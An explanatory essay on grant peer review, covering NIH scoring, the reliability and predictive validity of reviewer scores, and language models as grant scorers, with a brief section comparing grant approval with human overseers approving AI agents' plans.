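# Judging research before or after it is done: what grant review shows about approving AI plans

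## Judging a plan and judging its result

Ex ante evaluation means judging a project from its plan, before the work is done. Ex post evaluation means judging it from its results. Public research funders mostly evaluate ex ante. A scientist writes a proposal, other scientists in the field read and score it (peer review), and the agency funds the proposals it prefers. Funders that offer prizes or otherwise pay for results evaluate ex post. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of research in the life sciences, has worked ex ante since the late 1940s, and many agencies elsewhere have copied its system, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso note in *NIH Peer Review* (2012). Anyone who must approve another party's work, including people who supervise AI systems, also has to choose between judging the plan and judging the result.

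### One project, two verdicts

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, at the University of Utah, asked NIH to pay for three projects. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and unanimously disliked the third, an attempt at gene targeting in mammalian cells. Gene targeting alters one chosen gene by putting a piece of DNA into a cell, where it pairs with the matching sequence in the cell's own DNA and exchanges material with it. The reviewers thought the chance of the new DNA reaching its matching sequence was vanishingly small. NIH funded the grant anyway but advised Capecchi to drop the third project.

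Capecchi put almost all his effort into gene targeting. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed. By 1984 he had good evidence that gene targeting worked in cultured cells, and he applied to NIH again. In *Gene Targeting*, he recalls that the new critique opened with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

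The 1980 reviewers had the biology roughly right, even though the 1984 panel reached a different judgment. Capecchi also expected successful targeting to be rare, as he said in Smith's interview *Mario R. Capecchi* (2007), given on the day of the Nobel announcement. His lab later found about one on-target event for every thousand insertions at random places in the genome. He disagreed with the reviewers about whether a rare event was worth looking for. He thought a sensitive enough test could catch one, and that he could then work on making such events more frequent.

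Someone judging Capecchi's plan in 1980 could know the question, the method, his record and the precedents. The precedents came from simpler organisms such as bacteria, and gene targeting had not yet been shown in mammalian cells. Nobody, including Capecchi, could know the outcome.

Someone who judges a project by its result knows the outcome but still lacks other useful information. A project that had a one-in-twenty chance of success looks, once it has succeeded, much like one that was almost certain to succeed, so the result alone is weak evidence about whether the original forecast was reasonable. The result also doesn't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The value of the work may take decades to appear. The altered cells existed in a dish in 1984, but the mice with a single disabled gene, which laboratories now use routinely, came later. A judge who waits for results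 also cannot save the money if the project fails.

This story is still told because the research succeeded. Scientists who ignored similar advice and found nothing do not give Nobel interviews, so the case is not evidence of how often panels are wrong.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a biologist applies for an R01, NIH's standard grant for a project designed by the investigator. Azoulay and colleagues report that around 2012 an average R01 was worth $1.7 million over three to five years, and about one application in five succeeded. NIH sends the application to a study section, a panel of scientists from related fields. At least three members read it closely, write critiques and enter preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. NIH describes this procedure in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

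NIH reviewers long scored applications for significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. For applications due since January 2025, NIH has regrouped these five criteria into three factors: the importance of the research, its rigor and feasibility, and the expertise and resources behind it. Only the first two receive a numerical score, according to the University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, and innovation now shares its score with significance. Each reviewer also gives an "overall impact" score, which is not a sum or average of the others. NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) explains to applicants in *Scoring & Summary Statements* that reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit.

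The preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses, ordinarily the better half. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cuts that share to 30–35% in most meetings because the agency has more than 35,000 applications for its January 2027 round. Applications in the middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still be funded.

After the discussion, every panel member votes privately, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. Many applications, including R01s, then get a percentile score, where lower is also better. The percentile ranks the application against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from the National Institute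 of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS).

After the panel finishes, an advisory council at the relevant institute considers how well the application fits the institute's mission and public health needs. Program staff then draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the decision. Officials stressed at an August webinar (NIH, 2026) that the panel's and the council's reviews are both advisory.

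For a long time, the director's decision was often nearly automatic. About half of the institutes set a payline, the score at which funding stops. NIAID, for example, set a payline at the 12th percentile and funded every R01 application at or below it that had no administrative problem. Institutes made exceptions on both sides of the line. In November 2025, NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 round onward and to weigh the full reviews together with factors such as institute priorities, career stage, geography and budget. In August 2026, NIH proposed to go further by replacing the overall impact score and the percentile with a category ("most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed"). Panels would keep scoring, and applicants and staff would still receive the written critiques and the scores on individual criteria.

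If the biologist gets the award, she may do all of the planned work, some of it, or something else. A few years later she can apply for a renewal, which is a fresh application with new aims. It goes through peer review again, but reviewers now have results to look at. NIAID's *Apply for a Renewal* says that investigators need not have followed their original plan as long as they made progress, and that reviewers care more about meaningful results than about whether every planned experiment took place. A renewal is therefore judged partly ex ante and partly ex post. Capecchi was able to benefit from this because nobody stopped him from doing the third project after the 1980 panel advised against it, and the 1984 panel judged his results.

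### The score as a forecast

NIH defines impact as the likelihood that a project will exert a powerful influence on its field. An impact score is therefore a forecast, and we can ask how good it is.

Let V be the value of the finished work and S the score of the proposal. (NIH's numbers run backwards, with 1 as the best; take S as turned round, so that higher is better.) Two correlations matter, each taken over many proposals:

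- Predictive validity is the correlation of S with V. At 1, the scores would put proposals in a perfect straight-line relation to their later value. At 0, they would be no help.
- Reliability is the correlation between the scores S₁ and S₂ that two independent reviewers give the same proposals.

Reliability is easy to overlook once a panel has averaged its votes. At the NIH webinar, Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, gave the example of three reviewers who might each give an application a 3, or might give it a 1, a 3 and a 6. After discussion, the panel could arrive at a final score of 30 in both cases.

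The two correlations are connected. Suppose each reviewer's score is a judgment T that all competent reviewers would share, plus a private error that has nothing to do with T, with V or with anybody else's error. If the errors are equally large for all reviewers, the reliability r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from T, and a little algebra gives

corr(S, V) = √r × corr(T, V).

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the validity of a single reviewer's score cannot exceed √r. If r were 0.25, validity could be at most 0.5, even if the shared judgment were perfect. Averaging over several reviewers cancels some of the private error and raises that limit.

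Even when reliability is high, T can be a poor guide to V, because reviewers who have learned the same textbooks can all make the same mistake, as the unanimous reviewers of 1980 did. Adding more reviewers will not help in that case.

### Novelty, risk and legibility

People who complain about grant panels tend to use "novel", "risky" and "ambitious" as if they meant the same thing.

*Novelty* is how far a proposal departs from existing work. *Risk* is how uncertain it is that the project will succeed. Gene targeting in 1980 was both novel and risky, but a project can be one without the other. Sequencing the genome of an obscure beetle with standard equipment may be new but is hardly risky, while a tenth attempt to crystallize a difficult protein by the usual method is risky but not at all new. The distinction matters for evidence because researchers have used novelty, which is easier to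 measure, as a proxy for risk. One measure of novelty is the extent to which a paper combines references that no earlier paper had combined.

A project's risk is also separate from what its success would be worth. If a project has probability p of succeeding, is worth u if it succeeds and is worth nothing if it fails, its expected value is p × u. A safe project with p = 0.9 and u = 10 has an expected value of 9, while a long shot with p = 0.1 and u = 200 has an expected value of 20. A funder who cares about expected value should prefer the long shot, even though it has a 90% chance of failing. If the long shot's u were 50, its expected value would be only 5, and the safe project would be the better choice.

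That gives a workable definition of *conservatism* as a tendency to prefer safe or familiar proposals over others of equal or greater expected value. A panel is conservative when it turns down risky work that p × u favors, not merely when it turns down risky work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a panel has done this, because NIH's overall impact score combines p and u into one number. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, argue that reviewers should estimate the two separately and leave the multiplication to a formula. They suspect that when reviewers give a single score, worry about an unproven method keeps them from considering the small chance of a large success.

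A plan is *legible* if the evaluator can see and check its merits in advance, so legibility depends on the evaluator as well as the plan. Capecchi had spent years watching mammalian cells join up the DNA he injected, and he had worked out that they did it by matching sequences. This meant the cells already had the machinery he needed. His lab published the proof in 1982, two years after the application, so the strongest reason for optimism was clearer to him than it could have been to his reviewers.

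Good writing makes a plan more legible up to a point, but it can also make a plan seem more legible than it is. NIAID warns applicants that the clarity of the presentation "can make or break your application". But a well-written plan may still rest on a hunch that no reader can check, while a specialist may easily verify a badly written one. A bold plan can be legible if the argument for it is short and the evidence is public. Whether bold plans are usually harder to check than modest ones is an empirical question.

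### Two errors, one of them hidden

An approver with a limited budget can go wrong in two ways.

| | The work would succeed | The work would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | Correct approval | False approval: visible afterwards |
| **Refused** | False refusal: usually hidden | Correct refusal: usually hidden |

Raising the score required for approval produces fewer false approvals but more false refusals, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a more valid score reduces both.

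A false approval leaves a final report, a thin list of publications and an account of the money spent. A false refusal mostly leaves nothing, because unfunded work often isn't done, and then V never exists. The same is true of correct refusals, so a funder can't tell which of its rejections were mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes how this limits research on peer review, since every application has a score but only the funded ones have outcomes. Stephan and Franzoni point out that at NIH, outside researchers can't even study the rejected proposals, only the funded ones.

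False refusals sometimes become known when another funder pays for the work, a rival laboratory does the experiment, or the applicant spends money meant for something else, as Capecchi did. These cases are unrepresentative, since applicants who persist after a rejection probably have more confidence or more money than those who give up.

The imbalance may also affect the approver. A director looking back over ten years of decisions will find failures among the funded projects and almost no successes among the refused ones. Each failure looks like a reason to have been stricter, and the director will see few reasons to have been more lenient.

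### The same problem with AI systems

AI systems now submit plans for approval as well. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, may draft a plan for changing a company's software and wait for permission, or ask before each command it runs. The overseer is the person or other AI system that approves or rates these proposals. Like a study section, the overseer judges the plan before there is a result. Some researchers would also use the overseer's approval to train the agent, so that the ratings shape which plans it produces. An agent that needs permission for every step also lacks the leeway Capecchi had to pursue his third project anyway, so even fewer false refusals would come to light. The question is whether approving plans by how good they look in advance would favor unambitious plans that are easy to understand over better ones that are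 harder to check. People have long approved plans this way in grant review, and there is a good deal of data on it. But that data is about scientists judging other scientists, so applying it to AI is an analogy that needs checking against evidence from AI systems and the people who oversee them.

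## How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

Cole, Cole and Simon reported a direct test of funding decisions in 1981. They obtained a second set of reviews for 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded 75 and refused the other 75. The second reviews changed the decision for 25% of the proposals, according to Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. Deciding by coin toss would have changed about 50%, so the result lies halfway between perfect agreement and chance.

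In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, put all 140 proposals for an interdisciplinary program through two complete selection processes in parallel, which Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues describe in *Applicants as reviewers* (2026). In one, staff shortlisted half of the proposals, and a panel of eight scored those and met to discuss 42 of them. In the other, the 323 applicants scored one another's proposals without meeting, and each proposal got about ten reviews.

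The panel recommended eleven proposals and the applicants recommended ten, but only three were on both lists. Random picks would have shared about 0.8 proposals on average. Eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's discussion, so the two groups agreed fairly well on which proposals were good but much less on which were best. Part of the disagreement may come from different priorities, since interviews suggested that panelists gave more weight to feasibility and applicants to originality.

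### Scores from independent reviewers

Few funders can afford to run a whole review round twice, so most of the evidence on reliability comes from comparing the scores that several reviewers gave the same proposal in a single round.

For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had access to 2,267 applications from 2023 to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 6. Two reviewers' scores for the same application correlated at 0.24 on average, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across four funding calls. Jerrim and de Vries had earlier found a correlation of 0.2 in about 4,000 UK social science proposals.

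Other countries have similar figures. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 90,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and put the reliability of a single review between 0.18 and 0.29. It cites 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, where *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) studied 8,329 proposals. The literature review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists 0.23 for medical research in Finland. It also lists another study's figures of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences.

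Reliability can be low even when reviewers rarely differ by more than a point, because it also depends on how far apart the proposals are. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers were on average only 0.54 points from an application's mean score on a seven-point scale. That was the smallest gap of the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Its applications got such similar scores that small differences between reviewers could scramble their order.

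The same distinction helps explain an apparent exception, the very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships reported in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015). The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals might partly account for the agreement. If nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers will give similar scores, but those scores are little help to a funder who has to rank the proposals.

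### How many reviewers it takes

To see how much averaging helps, set the total variance of one reviewer's scores to 1. The shared judgment T contributes r of this (the reliability of a single reviewer), and private error contributes 1 − r. Averaging k independent reviewers leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k. The reliability of the average is then

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

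The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of reviewers' average score from the correlation between individual reviewers. With the UK figure of r = 0.24, the average of four reviewers has a reliability of 0.96/1.72, or 0.56. Reaching 0.8 takes about 13 reviewers.

R also limits validity, which cannot exceed √R. The table shows R and √R for r = 0.24. The last column shows how many winners a second, equally large group of reviewers would also choose if 100 proposals competed for 20 awards and scores followed a bell curve, compared with 4 by chance.

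| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Same winners, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 12 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 13 |

Researchers seem to expect about this level of agreement. *Can't We Do Better?* reports a survey in which they imagined two panels of ten experts, each choosing 20 of the same 100 proposals. More than half expected the panels to differ on at least 50% of the awards. That is a little less agreement than in the row for ten reviewers, but that row assumes all ten read every proposal and score it independently, which real panels seldom do.

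The Norwegian funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which gave their mean scores a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that these funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

Estimates of agreement are lower for NIH. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues used an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 real R01 proposals, with about 26 reviews of each. They estimated that three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 for the overall impact score and that 12 are needed for 0.5. These figures imply a reliability of only about 0.08 for a single reviewer. Hamilton reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that a smaller experiment with 25 NIH applications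 found no agreement among individual reviewers.

These two experiments probably understate how far NIH reviewers agree. NIH discloses only the applications it funds, so both teams had to ask successful scientists for their proposals. Some supplied an earlier version that NIH had turned down, but every project in both samples eventually won a grant. The samples therefore largely lacked weak proposals, which reviewers find easiest to agree on.

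This is range restriction, and its effect on reliability can be large. In the UK example, 0.24 of the variance came from differences between proposals and 0.76 from private error. If we keep only proposals of similar quality, so that the 0.24 shrinks to 0.06, reliability falls to 0.06/0.82, or about 0.07, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined the full range of submissions to NIH and to another US organization and showed that samples of top proposals will often produce a reliability estimate of zero even when reviewers agree across the whole range. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that the reliability of averaged scores was about 0.6 with all applications included. So the NIH experiments are better evidence about choosing among strong proposals than about reviewing in general,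 though choosing among strong proposals is most of what a funder with a 20% success rate has to do.

Reviewers in the study by Forscher and colleagues agreed most about the investigator. Three reviewers reached a reliability of roughly 0.3 on that criterion, while 17 or more would have been needed to reach 0.5 on the significance of the research. The researchers suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting publications and past grants. Different reviewers would get the same counts even if the counts had little to do with the project's merit. High agreement may therefore mean only that reviewers looked at something easy to check, and a funder who tried to raise reliability for its own sake could end up giving such things more weight.

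Graves and colleagues asked how often real awards depended on the panel's membership. They used the scores of 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, when panels had 7 to 13 members. For each application, they simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from the members' actual scores, so that some members counted twice and others not at all. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% fell below the funding line in some simulations, while 61% of all applications never rose above it in any simulation.

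An application counts as "sometimes funded" even if it loses in only a few of the simulated panels, so the 59% is not the share of awards that a new panel would have dropped. But the method misses some of the variation, because all the simulated panels came from people who had sat in the same room and heard the same two spokespersons for each application. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their simulated ones.

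### What discussion does

The UK councils send reviewers' scores and comments to a panel, whose members score the shortlisted applications before they meet. Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between panelists, well above the 0.24 between reviewers. Panelists may use the scale more consistently because each of them scores many applications. But they have also read the same reviews. If an application's reviews are too harsh, two panelists who rely on them will probably both score it too low, and this shared error will raise the correlation. The data are not enough to separate these explanations. Putting 0.38 into the Spearman-Brown formula would also be wrong, because the formula assumes independent errors.

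Meeting as a panel makes reviewers' scores depend still more on one another. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them among four mock panels that drew on the same 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Within panels, agreement among the three reviewers assigned to an application rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 afterward, or 0.67 when the whole panel's votes were included. Agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

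One application, which the researchers call "Molloy", shows how this can happen. Two panels initially gave it the same average score, 3.0 on the scale where 1 is best. In one panel, all three assigned reviewers moved to 4 after the discussion. The chair then said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was still a very good score. One reviewer switched to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. That panel's final score was 50, while the other panel's was 30.

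NIH's procedure also brings panel members' scores closer together. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members are expected to vote within that range or tell the panel that they are voting outside it.

The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them, because it rests on 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, all of which were later funded. But an earlier Finnish experiment with more applications also found no benefit from discussion. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that both reviewed the same 65 medical research proposals. Wang reports that the panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores did.

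Discussion can change who gets funded without making the decision more repeatable. Wang cites a study of many panels by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up.

### Different expertise or error?

Reviewers might disagree because they know different things, and a funder may choose them for their different knowledge. The discussion so far has treated disagreement as error.

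This is a good objection, and it shows that the limit on validity can fail. Suppose a project's value is the sum of two unrelated qualities that vary equally, the soundness of its statistics and the importance of its biology. A statistician judges the first perfectly and a biologist judges the second perfectly. Their scores have zero correlation, so the square-root rule implies that neither score has predictive validity. But each score correlates with the project's value at 0.71, and their average ranks every project correctly. The rule fails here because it counts anything only one reviewer sees as error, including accurate information about the project.

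The rule holds again if the funder picks reviewers at random from a pool that is half statisticians and half biologists. Two random reviewers then have the same expertise half the time, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A random reviewer's validity is still 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The objection is therefore strongest when a funder gives each proposal the full mix of expertise, and much weaker when reviewers are interchangeable and applicants get whoever is available.

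The evidence on whether expertise makes reviewers agree more is mixed. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed roughly 15% more. They suggest that experts may see more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that expertise made almost no difference to how often pairs of reviewers agreed that an application was fundable. Pairs with more expertise and pairs with less both agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and on only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance explains part of that gap, because when few applications clear a bar, two reviewers who judge independently will often agree that one falls short.

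Some disagreement has nothing to do with expertise. In the experiment Hamilton describes, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. In the Volkswagen trial, differences between reviewers, such as how strict they were, explained 20.0% of the variance in the applicants' scores, while differences between proposals explained only 8.9%. Strictness mattered much less in Norway, where correcting for each reviewer's usual scoring level would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the Norwegian disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, which could reflect either insight or noise.

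The experiments on discussion are a better test of whether reviewers disagree mainly because each knows something relevant that the others do not. If that were the reason, a meeting would let them combine what they know, and separate panels should then move closer to the same answer. The Finnish and American panels did not. This does not rule out the objection, since separate panels may have known different things, but it makes it unlikely that complementary expertise explains most of the disagreement.

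Even well-informed disagreement leaves an applicant's chances dependent on who happens to read the proposal. (Whether a divided panel is a sign of unusually valuable work is a separate question.)

### Language models as reviewers

Extra reviewers are expensive, but a language model can score a proposal many times at little cost. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to identify proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people check these proposals before the foundation rejects them.

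Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on the UK applications. To protect confidentiality, the funder allowed only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an internet connection. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. The researchers asked it for ten scores per application, varying the wording of the request slightly each time, and averaged them. These averages correlated at 0.26 with the average score of an application's reviewers and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores.

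The 0.24 between two human reviewers should be compared with the model's 0.19 with single reviewers. Its 0.26 with the reviewers' average is higher because averaging removes some of the error in the human scores, making them easier to match. With three reviewers per application, a correlation of 0.19 with each of them would produce about 0.26 with their average. The model did worse against panelists. Its average correlation with single panelists was 0.14, while panelists correlated with each other at 0.38. If a funder used the model to choose the better of two proposals, the choice would agree with the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

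Sandström and Thelwall point out in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) that low agreement among reviewers limits how far any outside system can agree with them. Even a model that reproduced the reviewers' shared judgment perfectly would correlate with one UK reviewer at only √0.24, or 0.49. Dividing 0.19 by 0.49 suggests that Gemma's scores correlate with the shared judgment at about 0.38, compared with 0.49 for a human reviewer's scores.

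These numbers probably understate what language models can do. The models were small or mid-sized, well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and they received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while human reviewers could also consider the team and the budget. Sandström and Thelwall's own test used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with expert scores when it received the full text and 0.33 when it received only the title and summary, though the sample was small. Ding and colleagues (2025) found correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 at a physics facility, depending on the year and the model, but the proposals were specialized applications to use the facility's equipment.

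Ten scores from one model are also not equivalent to ten reviewers, because averaging scores from differently worded prompts removes some random variation but not the errors the model makes every time. All of these tests use experts' scores as the right answer, so a model could get a perfect result by making the same mistakes as the experts.

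## How well review scores predict results

Low reliability limits the predictive validity of review scores, but measuring that validity requires comparing the scores with V, the value of the finished work. Nearly all studies have estimated V by counting publications and citations. Most have used NIH data, because NIH requires grant holders to name the grant in the resulting papers. Between 2014 and 2016, several teams linked such papers to the scores of the original applications and reached conclusions that seemed to contradict one another.

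### The dispute over NIH scores

In 2014 Danthi and colleagues examined 1,492 R01 grants from NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Wang reports that no citation measure improved steadily with better percentile scores.

In April 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a much larger study, covering 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. For each grant they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents.

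Better scores might go with better results only because reviewers favor scientists with strong records, who tend to publish well anyway. If so, an agency could skip the review and count the papers on each applicant's CV. To test this, Li and Agha compared progressively more similar grants. The table shows how much lower output was when a grant's score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

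| Grants compared | Citations | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| All funded grants | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Same study section, year and institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| Also similar publication records | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also similar career stage, past grants, university and demographics | −14.8% | −7.3% |

Among similar applicants, a score one standard deviation better was associated with about 17% more citations and 8% more publications. Most of the link with citations remained after the controls, so reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that was not in the CVs.

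The link between review scores and results was stronger for rare successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The link was also somewhat stronger for renewals, where a one-point difference in percentile score was associated with a 1.8% difference in citations, compared with 1.3% for new projects. This may be partly because reviewers of a renewal can see earlier results.

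In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren said the study suggested reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Three months later, Lauer and colleagues, in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), reported on 6,873 new R01 grants from NHLBI. They counted the articles in the top 10% by citations for their topic, type and year. Better-scored grants produced somewhat more of these articles, but they also had bigger budgets, and the number of these articles per million dollars did not differ by score.

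Output per dollar is a fair measure of value for money, but it can obscure how well reviewers choose projects. If doubling a budget less than doubles the output, large grants will look worse per dollar even when reviewers have picked the best projects. Li and Agha instead compared grants of similar size, and their estimate for citations hardly changed.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed Li and Agha's data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since NIH paylines had seldom gone beyond the 20th percentile. They found that scores within that group poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

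Fang and colleagues' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Here it is the probability that a grant drawn at random from the more-cited half has a better score than one drawn at random from the less-cited half, with a tie counting as one-half. Scores that ranked every grant in the more-cited half above every grant in the other would give 1.0, and random scores would give 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.54. The mean percentile was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the other. For the NHLBI grants, Lauer and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.52.

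Even among the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% had no recorded citations. Some of these grants may have led to cited papers that are missing from the data, which include only papers that acknowledge the grant. Researchers sometimes forget to do this.

### Averages and single grants

Both results can be true, and the figures from Fang and colleagues support both. Li and Agha measured a difference between averages, while Fang and colleagues examined how well a score sorts individual grants.

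Among grants scored in the top 20 percentiles, each one-point improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations on average. Scores in this range had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so an improvement of one standard deviation was associated with about 54 more citations. The citations of individual grants had a standard deviation of roughly 600, which makes the correlation between scores and citations about 54/600, or 0.09. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in citations that scores explained, which was less than 1%.

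This small correlation can still be useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants. If it chose the better-scored half of these grants instead of a random half, it could expect nearly 50 more citations per grant. The average in Li and Agha's full sample was 291. But when an applicant loses to a rival by a few points, the scores are almost no help in predicting which of the two projects would have done better.

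That calculation assumes the link reflects reviewers' judgment, but Fang and colleagues give a reason for caution. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the score cutoffs for funding became stricter. Recent grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of how well reviewers judged them. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year, so even their low figures may slightly overstate how well scores predict results.

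The AUC is also a flawed measure of reviewers' skill, because a low value can mean either that the reviewers are poor judges or that the outcomes depend heavily on luck. Imagine that half of all proposals have a 20% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance, and that a reviewer knows exactly which are which. Funding the first group would produce twice as many successes as funding the second. Yet the reviewer's AUC would be only about 0.60, because most projects in both groups fail.

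Unreliable scoring can't fully explain why the correlation between scores and citations was only 0.09. In the experiment with real R01 proposals described earlier, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2, which would still allow a correlation of up to 0.45. Either the reviewers' shared judgment predicts citations poorly among good proposals, or nobody could have predicted most of the variation in citations.

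*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures and the Implications* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) examined a biomedical program outside NIH that received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. Applications were scored from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and citations were adjusted for the age of each paper. The study reported that scores explained 44% of the variation in citations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. This seems much better than the NIH results, but the strength of the relationship depends heavily on whether researchers look at averages.

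But they had first grouped grants with identical scores and averaged each group's citations, which removes much of the luck that separates one grant from another. The 44% therefore describes how well a score predicts a group's average citations, though some groups contained only one grant. They also compared the better-scored and worse-scored grants individually, and that test implies a correlation of only about 0.18. This is positive and higher than Fang's, but far below 0.66.

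### How much the top scores tell

Fang and colleagues also found that grants with percentile scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but that applications from the 3rd to the 20th percentile were indistinguishable by citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that reviewers can recognize the top 2% and the underperformers but have essentially no ability to rank the proposals in between.

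The evidence that review scores predict nothing is weaker. Neighboring percentiles may not differ significantly even if output falls steadily across the whole range, because the difference between neighbors is small. When Li and Agha restricted their analysis to scores of 15 or better, a one-point difference in percentile corresponded to a 2.9% difference in citations, a larger effect than in the full sample. The very best grants may account for some of this effect.

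Li and Agha's curve for the most-cited 0.1% of papers was steep near the best scores and then flattened. Grants near percentile 0 each produced about 0.05 more of these papers than grants near percentile 10, or one extra for every 20 grants. That difference is as large as the average number produced per funded grant. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. The scores seem to become less informative gradually, and there may be no sharp cutoff.

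Fame may also explain the success of the top 2%, because it can bring scientists both excellent scores and citations, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. Li and Agha controlled for publication record and university, which makes fame less likely to be the main cause, but these controls can't capture every kind of reputation.

### When only the winners have results

None of these studies includes rejected applications. As the previous section described, range restriction lowers reliability when a sample contains only strong proposals. It also lowers predictive validity, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

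Suppose scores and later value correlate at 0.40 among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Scores then account for 0.40², or 0.16, of the variance in value, and everything else accounts for 0.84. Now suppose the funder supports only the top-scoring fifth. The winners' scores are close together, with a variance of about 0.22 instead of 1. The contribution of scores to the variance in value shrinks to 0.16 × 0.22, or 0.035, while the 0.84 stays as it was. Among the winners, the correlation is

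√(0.035 / (0.035 + 0.84)) = 0.20.

The reviewers are as good as before, but the correlation has halved because nobody can see how the low-scored proposals would have turned out.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, showed how severe the restriction is at NIH. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications they analyzed, which were for new R01 grants in 2007 and 2008. Almost half of the funded applications scored in the top 10 percentiles, and 97% scored in the top 30.

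The psychologist Robert Thorndike developed a test to choose trainee pilots, and results were available for candidates across the full range of scores. The scores correlated at 0.64 with whether candidates completed the training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The bell-curve formula gives about 0.34, so it is a rough guide to how much the correlation falls when only top scorers are counted.

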